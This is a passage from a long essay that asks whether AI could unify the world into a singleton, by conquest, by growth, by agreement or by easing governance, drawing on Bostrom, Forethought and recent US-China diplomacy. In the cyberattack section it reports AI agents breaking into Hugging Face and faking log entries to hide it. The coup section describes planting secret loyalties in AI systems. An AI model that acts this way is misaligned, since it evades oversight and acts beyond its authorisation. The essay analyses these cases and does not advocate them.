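A broad definition of a singleton makes the hypothesis more probable but less informative. Bostrom says a singleton could arise if all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values. Those values, together with everyone who holds them, would then be an "agency" in his sense, even without a conquest or treaty.

Assadi gives several reasons why values might converge. Political disagreements may really be about what works, and better social science could settle them. If there are objective moral facts, people might discover them as they discovered the laws of physics. Even if there are none, people might reach similar conclusions if they thought carefully enough about what they wanted. All of this is possible, but people who share values can still fight. Two devout groups that agree on almost everything may go to war over who should lead,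 and two governments that both want peace may each suspect the other of planning an attack.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on singletons, created by Pablo, requires only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent", so a world of 200 countries might qualify if they coordinated well enough. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Assadi acknowledges that it can be hard to tell strong coordination from a world government, and is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under its first constitution, between 1781 and 1789. The definition still excludes today's world, where no agency can stop a great power from going to war.

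The hypothesis could also come true even if no people survived. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues point out in *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, that a singleton might destroy civilisation as soon as it took power. A machine that killed everyone and then faced no rival would fulfil Bostrom's prediction, but Carneiro and Wendt would be unlikely to count that as the political unification of humanity.

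Bostrom has a good reason for using such a broad concept, since all singletons can solve global coordination problems and he wants to know whether our descendants will have that ability. But "more likely true than not" is his estimate for all kinds of singleton, not for the union of nations alone. He doesn't divide that estimate among the routes. To use invented figures, if he gave the hypothesis a 60 per cent chance and thought a third of that came from machines or shared values, he would give political unification only 40 per cent.

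### Cryptography and resistance

New technology can also work against a singleton. Bostrom mentions cryptography, which lets people communicate and trade in secret. This would make it harder to rule by watching everyone, particularly as more of the economy moves online. He limits this point to singletons that depend on strong central control, so one based on a shared moral code might survive.

Wright gives an earlier example, Martin Luther's protest against the Catholic Church in 1517. Within weeks, printers in several German cities were selling copies of Luther's arguments, and people who disliked the Church discovered how many others felt the same way. The religious wars that followed cost both the pope and the Habsburg emperors territory. Cheap communication had helped rulers send orders, but it also helped their opponents organise. It is therefore risky to infer from the growth of global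 communication that power will become more concentrated.

People may also resist a singleton because it could turn out badly. Bostrom compares a singleton to putting all one's eggs in one basket. When a single country adopts a disastrous policy, its people can leave, borrow ideas from abroad or be invaded by a better-run neighbour. None of this would help under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's essay similarly argues that the example of the West's success helped to end communism in eastern Europe. Bostrom allows that if the risks outweigh the benefits, "enlightened resistance" may make a singleton less likely. Resistance would do less against a group that already had a decisive lead.

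The economist Robin Hanson expects an attempt at world government fairly soon, but expects it to go badly. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he writes that the growth of governments and other organisations over the last few centuries may be the greatest change of the industrial era. According to Assadi, Hanson also thinks that national elites are merging into a global elite, which could gradually become a kind of world government. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning.

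Hanson's pessimism comes from what he calls empire bias, a tendency to make organisations larger and more intrusive than is efficient. Competition restrains this in ordinary states, because badly run ones lose wars or fall visibly behind. A world government would have no competitors. It would also have no foreign enemy to inspire loyalty, so Hanson thinks it would promise too much, disappoint people and leave many determined never to try world government again.

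He also thinks a bad world government might survive. Soviet citizens eventually realised how much more productive the West was, but the citizens of a worldwide Soviet Union would have had nothing to compare it with. A weak world government would probably collapse, and the memory would make another attempt harder, while one with enough power to suppress its critics could last a very long time. Hanson's views therefore support the forecast that unification will be attempted early much more than the forecast that it will last.

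### Settlements beyond central control

Space settlement is the most serious long-term threat to the hypothesis because it would bring back the slow communication that once made distant provinces hard to control. The nearest other star is just over four light years away, so an order and its reply would take about eight and a half years. By the time a distant government heard of a revolt, the rebels might have had years to prepare.

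Independent colonies would also end the circumscription that Carneiro's theory relies on, at least for those who could afford the journey.

Bostrom considers this difficulty in a footnote to *The Future of Human Evolution* and thinks it is basically technical. A singleton could give all the colonists it sent out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and require them to pass that desire on to their descendants. The singleton would check each new generation more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of disobedience would approach zero. It could also postpone settlement until it had the necessary technology.

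A falling chance of disobedience may not be enough, because the number of colonies would grow. Suppose each colony founds ten more, so there are ten in the first generation, a hundred in the second and a million in the sixth. If each has a one in a million chance of rebelling, the sixth generation should produce about one rebel colony and the seventh about ten. To keep the expected total from growing without limit, the chance would have to fall more than tenfold with each generation until the colonies ran out of places to settle. A single rebel might not matter if its loyal neighbours noticed it in time and could defeat it.

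This solution also assumes that a singleton unites the Earth before independent groups settle other star systems. If those groups settle first, the chance of a singleton could fall sharply and stay low, which is another reason to doubt that the yearly chance will remain constant. No one has yet founded a colony that could survive without supplies from Earth, so there may be plenty of time, but the order of events matters more than the total time available.

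Bostrom's definition allows many singletons to exist in the universe if they are too far apart to affect one another. Assadi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's prediction that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other. Each group might then have its own singleton descended from life on Earth. It is unclear whether this would fulfil Bostrom's hypothesis, which refers to a singleton rather than several.

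### Whether only a singleton could control evolution

Bostrom's strongest argument about singletons is that the future might need one. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he imagines that people can copy their minds into computers. Some copies save effort by using specialised software for arithmetic, talking and eventually making decisions. They outcompete the copies that do everything themselves, and in the end nobody conscious may be left. In another scenario, the winners are still conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that keep their consciousness and their interest in things like friendship, art and play.

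Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents. One is to prevent ruthless competitors from ever arising, which he thinks is hopeless because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and copy themselves without limit. The other is to change the rules so that eudaemonic agents can prosper, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising those who do without it.

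A country that did this alone would fall behind. Suppose two countries start equally rich, but one grows at 3 per cent a year and the other at 2 per cent because it protects its people's leisure. After 500 years the first is about 130 times richer. The slower country may be conquered, or it may foresee this and drop its policy long before. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it would have no outside competitors.

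Assadi disputes the word "only". If defence became much easier than attack, a less productive society could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years while farmers took over most of the world's fertile land, because the islands were hard to reach. Bostrom would answer that the society would still control a shrinking share of all resources, and the rest would go to waste. This is a loss if one cares about the whole universe, but the society itself might be content.

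Even if Bostrom is right, his conclusion is about what it would take to avoid a bad future. He says he does not know whether evolution will lead to such a future, and he warns that creating a singleton could make a permanent global tyranny more likely. People might need a singleton to protect what they value and still not get one. Assadi illustrates this with the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change, but farming fed larger populations, which won the fights over land. Stopping it would have taken worldwide coordination, which no one could provide.

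Bostrom describes one way competition might lead to a singleton. Advanced beings might be able to prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. If a war for resources broke out, rival alliances would bargain for members, and the winning alliance could never split. It would be a singleton even if none of its members had set out to create one. This is a reason to expect a singleton, but it depends on a technology that nobody has, and on one alliance defeating all the others without destroying everyone.

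## Whether AI could unify the world by conquest or by agreement

Bostrom's 2005 note gave only a few sentences to the idea of an unbeatable technological lead. He returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass people at almost every kind of thinking. He asked whether the first group to build such a machine would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology or power large enough to achieve complete world domination.

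Bostrom's answer depends on how long a machine takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence, compared with how far behind the nearest rival is. If the rival is six months behind and the change takes a week, the leader finishes long before the rival starts. If the change takes thirty years, the two go through it almost side by side, and the rival can copy what the leader learns. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the change took months or a few years.

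He described the speed of the change as the effort put into improving the machine divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the machine does most of that work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, so progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as fast.

A group with a decisive advantage might still choose not to use it for conquest, as the United States did while it alone had atomic bombs. Bostrom suggested that people hold back because they want things besides power, doubt that they would win, and have trouble agreeing. He expected less restraint from a machine, which might have no colleagues to persuade and a goal that more resources would always help it achieve.

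### Growth that speeds up with size

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by outgrowing the rest of the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility and describes its conclusions as tentative.

Two economies that grow at the same fixed rate keep the same relative size. If both grow by 3 per cent a year and one starts twice as large, it will still be twice as large in a century. But suppose growth speeds up with size, so that an economy of size *Y* grows according to

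d*Y*/d*t* = 0.03*Y*²

The growth rate is then 3 per cent a year when *Y* is 1 and 30 per cent when *Y* is 10. An economy that starts at *Y*₀ will, after *t* years, have reached

*Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − 0.03*Y*₀*t*)

The table follows one economy that starts at 1 and another that starts at 0.5.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
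| 20 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 33 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

Both economies follow the same path, with the smaller one always about 33 years behind. In year 33, the smaller economy has almost reached the larger one's starting size. The ratio between them rises sharply because the larger economy now grows much faster than it did at the start. The formula has to fail eventually, since it gives the larger economy infinite output four months later.

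The result depends heavily on the exponent. If growth were proportional to the square root of *Y* instead of its square, the twofold lead would shrink to a factor of about 1.6 after 30 years. A lead stays constant if the growth rate is fixed, widens if the rate rises with *Y*, and shrinks if the rate falls as *Y* grows.

Forethought expects growth to speed up after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it takes to include machines that can do physical as well as mental work. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI, it could build workers whose output would pay for more workers. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Output has recently doubled about every 30 years, and it would have to double every couple of years for one country to leave the rest far behind.

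### Trade, copying and the threshold of one half

Trade changes the calculation because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries formed a trading bloc three times its size, the same formula would make the bloc 21 times larger than the United States after ten years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

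Forethought considers this plausible for whichever country leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now about one to three. If AI raised that ratio eightfold, the American share of world output would rise to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

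No country makes everything it needs, however. The machines that print advanced chips come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Forethought thinks a country might accept that loss, because an economy that doubles every year would recover in less than two years. The country might also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

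The objection Forethought finds hardest to answer is that lagging countries can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technologies invented elsewhere, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with training techniques from American companies. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with foreign workers, factories and raw materials. Forethought imagines AI systems teaching German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots would build more robots in Germany, and the new industry would spread around the world even if all the AI were American.

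Washington could prevent this only by barring American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI might also make such an effort.

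A coalition of this kind would be a singleton only if it could act as a single agent. Forethought worries that 51 out of 100 equal parties could outgrow the other 49, and that 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition. If they joined anyway and nothing stopped the splits, the coalition would shrink from 26 to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, when neither party would have a majority. Forethought answers that a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government could stop parts of the country from breaking away. Both answers are reasonable, though shared ideology has a poor record of holding coalitions together. Communist ideology did not prevent the Soviet Union and China from fighting on their border in 1969.

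A country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would stay ahead even after its rivals had caught up in technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources, especially if other countries understood what was at stake.

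Forethought also considers whether a single company could do it. A company that started with a trillion dollars' worth of machines and doubled them every month would own $512 trillion's worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion the whole world has now. Forethought first thought a doubling time of about a year more likely, though it later became less sceptical. The company would also need a monopoly on the best AI throughout those nine months, and a government that let it carry on.

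### How large the lead is now

The best public measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones that companies run on their own computers. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

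Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this is also a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. The scores are uncertain by several points, and the lead could be longer than release dates suggest if a company uses its best model privately before selling it.

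How far open models lag varies by subject. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October entry puts them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and a September entry puts them about seven months behind in reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The newsletter Interconnects AI reports that the gap has stayed between about three and seven months since DeepSeek's R1. It warns that test scores are an incomplete measure, because the tests give models simple tools instead of the software they were trained to work with.

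By Bostrom's reasoning, how much advantage a four-month lead gives depends on whether AI research is about to speed up dramatically. If some useful ability doubles every four months, the leader has twice as much of it as the follower. If it doubles every week, four months contain about 17 doublings, and the leader has about 130,000 times as much.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out the condition for this. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find still better algorithms. Existing discoveries also affect later ones directly, usually by leaving only the harder problems. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress speeds up without any growth in human effort or computing power if

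(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of algorithms on capabilities) × (effect of capabilities on new discoveries) > 1

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If the last value rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06 and progress accelerates. In the growth formula with *Y*², the corresponding figure is 2, far above the threshold.

They estimate from real data that the condition would hold if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much faster engineers work suggest that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. By this estimate, the feedback cannot yet sustain an acceleration, but it has been getting stronger.

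In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the estimate's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. An acceleration could start and then stall for lack of data, computing power for experiments, or human judgement about which ideas are worth trying. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these limits, and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". So nobody appears to have a decisive lead at present, but the figures give little assurance about the next few years.

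### From better models to military power

A country with the best AI models would still have to turn them into military power, which involves several slower steps. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extraordinarily good at AI research while helping much less with designing an aircraft or training its crew. Weapons also need factories, materials and tests. If a new missile defence takes five years to build, a country four months behind in AI has plenty of time to respond.

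The leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. If a rival has 200 warheads and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all 200 is only about 13 per cent. The chance could be higher if the warheads' fates are linked, since a cyberattack on the system that controls them might disable them all at once. But the attacker could not safely test such an attack in advance, and a government would have to be very confident that it would work before risking retaliation against its cities.

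Cyberattack is probably the quickest way to turn a better AI model into power, because it needs no factories. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents also faked log entries to hide what they had done. Australian authorities have since reported that an OpenAI agent got into one of their health data portals. These incidents show that AI can get into real networks without being ordered to. Disabling another country's armed forces would be much harder, since they would resist and could fall back on older equipment.

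The gap in hardware may matter more than the gap in models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the United States would have much more time to turn its lead into weapons.

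Washington has begun to do some of what Forethought thinks a bid for dominance would require. In the same week it tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. The day before, the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. The ten signatories, listed in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, do not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

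The effort is also less consistent than Forethought's argument requires. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, and according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump suggested it might be able to buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. A government determined to outgrow China would be unlikely to plan to sell it better chips, even if those chips were no longer the best available.

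### Sabotage by rivals

Forethought deliberately leaves out how other countries would respond if they saw one pulling ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is mainly about that response. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival that is close to building superintelligence. The rival might control the superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control and endanger everyone, including itself. Either outcome would threaten the state's survival, so it would rather stop the project than wait. The state could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of the rival's models, then launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally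 bomb them. They call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes relations among the great powers, and that the threat should deter bids for dominance.

Their argument is stronger when the lead is short. A leader four months ahead falls behind the saboteur if sabotage sets it back six months, but a leader three years ahead would have to be set back that far six times before the saboteur drew level.

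Critics reply that it is hard to tell when a project has become dangerous. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a training run that is about to produce superintelligence may look from outside much like one that will produce a slightly better chatbot. A state that acts on suspicion may therefore start a war over an ordinary product, while one that waits for proof may act too late, particularly if AI begins to speed up AI research.

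Sabotage may also only delay an AI project. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A company can spread its computing over many sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere. American leaders might also doubt that China would dare to launch an air strike on a data centre in Virginia, because that would be an attack on a nuclear power.

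Supporters can answer that even an uncertain threat works if it makes a bid for dominance look worse than restraint, and that months of delay could be enough when the race is close. That seems right while the gap is small. The argument weakens if one side gets far ahead before the other notices, which is also when a decisive advantage would be most likely.

If the threat of sabotage works, the world remains divided. Bostrom noted that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and risky where opponents have significant power. But mutual sabotage would be unpleasant to live with, because each government would constantly be guessing what AI the other was training. Both might prefer to agree to inspections.

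### Agreement under shared danger

Danger from AI gives rival governments an unusual reason to cooperate. A country's new missile mainly threatens its enemies, but an AI system that its makers can't control may harm the makers first. That risk could make governments more willing to accept a common authority than the fear of war has.

The nearest precedent for unifying the world by agreement is the Baruch Plan, which collapsed little more than a year after Hiroshima. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous use of atomic energy, with power to inspect any country and no veto to protect violators. Countries would have given up real sovereignty, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first and would not give up its veto.

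The United States and China have so far attempted much less with AI. In September 2026 they discussed it for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to keep exchanging views on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

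The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that before the incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. One such incident might be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If governments follow Triolo's advice, shared danger will at first give each state more authority over its own companies without moving any authority to a body above states.

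Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne, he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but later said no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version could allow machines to make many smaller decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

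The table sets these steps beside those that would come closer to a common government.

| Arrangement | What a government gives up | United States and China by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging views | Nothing | Begun |
| Reporting incidents | Some secrecy | Agreed in principle |
| Following a shared rule | Some freedom, until it changes its mind | Human involvement in military decisions |
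| Admitting inspectors | The ability to cheat unseen | Nothing announced |
| Obeying a common authority | The right to decide for itself | Nothing announced |

The first three rows are agreements between sovereign states, which either government can abandon at any time. Only the last row would transfer any sovereignty, although inspection would make that step easier by showing each side what the other was doing. Trump seems to rule out the last row. On the day he met Xi, he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific countries that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Xi is more welcoming in public. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes his call for a "symphony of international cooperation". But he was recommending open-source models and help for developing countries, neither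 of which would require China to obey anyone.

The agreements also depend on the two men who made them. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", a remark CNA reported just after Trump's party had lost both houses of Congress. An authority that could bind the two countries would have to work under other leaders too.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China now allow. According to VOA, he said that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A country with that belief has little reason to accept rules that would keep it behind, and the leader has little reason to let an outside authority stop it if it expects to win. If the lead were much larger, the follower might give up hope of catching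 up, but the leader would then have less need to agree to anything.

Ordinary treaties may be enough while a secret violation gains a country only a few months. But if AI research began to speed itself up, a single violation could give a country a decisive lead. Governments would then need an authority that could inspect and enforce, but they would also be more tempted to cheat and less willing to trust the inspectors.

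This evidence is at most a few months old, and the incidents behind it did limited damage. An AI disaster that killed many people might change what governments will accept, as Bostrom would expect. It might also lead governments to take control of their own AI industries and blame each other, as they did with much else during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### A single event in place of a trend

Neither route works much like the process behind Carneiro's count. The number of polities fell over more than three millennia as thousands of villages, chiefdoms and kingdoms absorbed their neighbours, and no single merger changed the total much. A decisive advantage in AI could reduce about 200 independent powers to one, perhaps within a few years. The probability of this depends on how strongly AI research feeds back on itself, how quickly rivals copy, and what they do when they fall behind. If the feedback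 stays weak, AI may never unite the world by conquest. A count of past polities measures none of these factors, so its halving time of 309 years can't be used to predict whether or when such a conquest would happen.

Regions have tended to unite when one part could outmatch all the others combined, as northern China could. Forethought's threshold for conquest by growth, half of world output, is an economic version of that condition. This history is some reason to take seriously the possibility that a country past the threshold could unify the world, but it is no reason to expect that any country will pass it.

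Unification by agreement has even less precedent than unification by conquest. Governments gave neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations control of their armies. If AI persuaded them to hand over that control, this would be the first such transfer among great powers, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

A country with a decisive advantage would not need to annex any others. It could leave every other government in place, with its parliament and its seat at the United Nations, but forbid them all to build rival AI systems. If it could also overrule them on taxes and borders whenever it chose, Bostrom's hypothesis would have come true even though the number of states had not changed.

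## Whether AI makes large states easier to govern and hold together

A power that united the world would still have to govern it, and large states have usually been hard to hold together. Rulers heard of trouble too late, relied on governors and generals with ambitions of their own, could not garrison every province, and governed peoples who wanted different laws. AI could ease all these difficulties. But it could also ease some of them for small states and give rebels new tools.

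### Information and orders

Messages already cross the world in seconds, but rulers can't read them all, so they rely on layers of officials who each condense the reports from below. Every layer loses some information. If each official supervises eight people, a hierarchy covering all eight billion people on Earth needs eleven layers. If each layer passes on 90 per cent of what matters, about 31 per cent reaches the top. If AI let each official supervise a hundred people, the hierarchy would need only five layers and, at the same rate of loss, about 59 per cent would reach the top.

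A country of six million people would gain less, because its hierarchy was shorter to begin with. It would go from eight layers to four, and the share reaching the top would rise from 43 to 66 per cent. The small country's government would still know its people better than a world government would, but by a much narrower margin. These numbers are invented, and real officials also lie, but the example shows why reducing the work of reading should help large states most.

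Some governments already use automated surveillance tools. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that working surveillance systems already perform several tasks that language models do well, such as sorting texts and mapping who is connected to whom. Russia's Oculus project, for instance, automatically detects banned material online and monitors the people who share it.

Xu (2020) observes that dictators don't know in detail how each citizen feels about the regime, so they can't efficiently divide their resources between punishing opponents and buying them off. Surveillance supplies some of that information. But people who know the state is reading their messages become careful, so a model trained on those messages mostly reflects what people consider safe to say rather than what they think.

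### Officials and soldiers who may refuse

A ruler also needs people to carry out orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but the elite troops they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The United States Institute of Peace report *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warns that digital control leaves protesters fewer chances to win over a regime's supporters.

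Officials more often disobey by doing very little. Chinese cities employ grid workers, each of whom watches over a group of households, settles disputes and reports trouble. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) reports, based on interviews, that many neighbourhoods score such workers out of ten each month. A worker who fails to visit people the government considers a threat loses one point, and one who lets a complaint grow into collective action loses two to five.

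Cities can now also monitor these workers electronically. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes how the sociologist Han Zhang used 51,611 government procurement contracts to identify the cities that do this. The workers carry phones that track their movements, and they must upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Protests fell significantly in cities that introduced this monitoring. Zhang argues that the government has solved the problem of shirking, but the fall in protests may have other causes, since a city that monitors its grid workers more closely may be tightening other controls too. If he is even partly right, though, one of the oldest weaknesses of large states, that a capital can't tell what its distant officials are doing, is becoming much easier to fix.

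AI might also replace the officials. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If machines did that work, a very small group could seize power and keep it. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state could have military and government systems built to obey him personally instead of the law.
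- Someone with access to the systems during development could give them a secret loyalty, and if those systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan the coup, run cyberattacks or design weapons.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose remedies, such as training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and making sure several institutions have access to the best systems.

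Powhatan held his chiefdom together by putting brothers and sons in charge of its parts. A ruler with loyal AI could put a copy of the same system in charge of every province, and the copies would have no children to put in power. But he would have to be very sure of their loyalty, because AI systems can act without orders, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Copies of one system might also all mutiny at once, which human officers rarely do, because identical copies share the same faults.

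A coup changes who rules a state but not the number of states. It would matter for unification mainly in a country already pulling far ahead of the rest, because fewer people at home could stop the new rulers from using that lead. Secret control of AI could also work against unification, since a provincial governor who had it in his own province would be well placed to break away.

### Protest and secession

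Most of the evidence on whether surveillance prevents revolt comes from China and concerns protest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs, then compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests and with records of which cities had bought facial recognition. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone did not reliably change the total number of protests in a city. They discouraged protest within about 200 metres, but some of it seems to have moved nearby. The paper suggests that cameras only make people careful about where they protest, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers early.

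Guo's results are compatible with this. Both cameras and human agents were associated with fewer protests, but only having more agents made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest. The agents knew the residents and could promise help to some and threaten others. So far, automated surveillance seems to work best alongside people who can visit residents in person.

It is hard to tell how much of this is cause and effect. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes research in which economists matched 9,267 incidents of unrest with almost three million Chinese government contracts, and found that local governments bought much more facial recognition in the quarter after an incident. Protests tend to die down after a peak anyway, so equipment bought at the peak will look effective even if it does nothing. The economists used the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets,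 to get a better idea of how well the technology worked. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control* reports that they still said they "cannot directly estimate the effect".

Other evidence suggests the effect is limited. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. They argue that surveillance made people more compliant at first, but that the effect weakened as people got used to it and learned how much they could get away with. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, note that recorded dissent in China has kept rising. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country and ended in open criticism of the central leadership. Surveillance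 may still have kept protests below the number there would otherwise have been.

Protests about wages or lockdowns are also quite different from secession. The closest case is Xinjiang, where China monitors the Uyghur population by combining biometric records, phone tracking and AI-generated risk scores. But the government also detained enormous numbers of people there and hired many police, so nobody can say how much the AI contributed. Xinjiang suggests that a rich state can hold a restive region if it is willing to be brutal. A world government would have to do this in many regions at once, with no larger population outside them to recruit police from.

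Governments elsewhere are buying similar equipment. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years when they had unrest, and their purchases had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted them. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. Political institutions deteriorated at around the same time, but governments facing unrest take many measures at once, and surveillance AI may have contributed little to the deterioration.

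Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps these buyers more than it helps China, which already had a dense network of informers and neighbourhood committees. A government without such a network can now buy some of the same control ready-made. This is a problem for forecasts of a world state, because the technology that might one day help a world government keep its provinces together is already helping some two hundred existing governments do the same.

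AI may also make it harder to escape a government by moving abroad. *How AI is powering transnational repression*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes how governments use facial recognition and other tools to track critics who have left the country. If a government can watch and threaten people wherever they settle, they face a kind of circumscription. But this applies to individuals, and it strengthens the states they fled without making one state submit to another.

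### Languages, preferences and the price of a government

Large states also have to govern people who want different things, the drawback of size that Alesina and Spolaore weighed in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). The simple version of their model gave the cheapest number of states as

*N* = ½√(*a*/*k*)

with *a* for the cost of people's differences and *k* for the fixed cost of a government.

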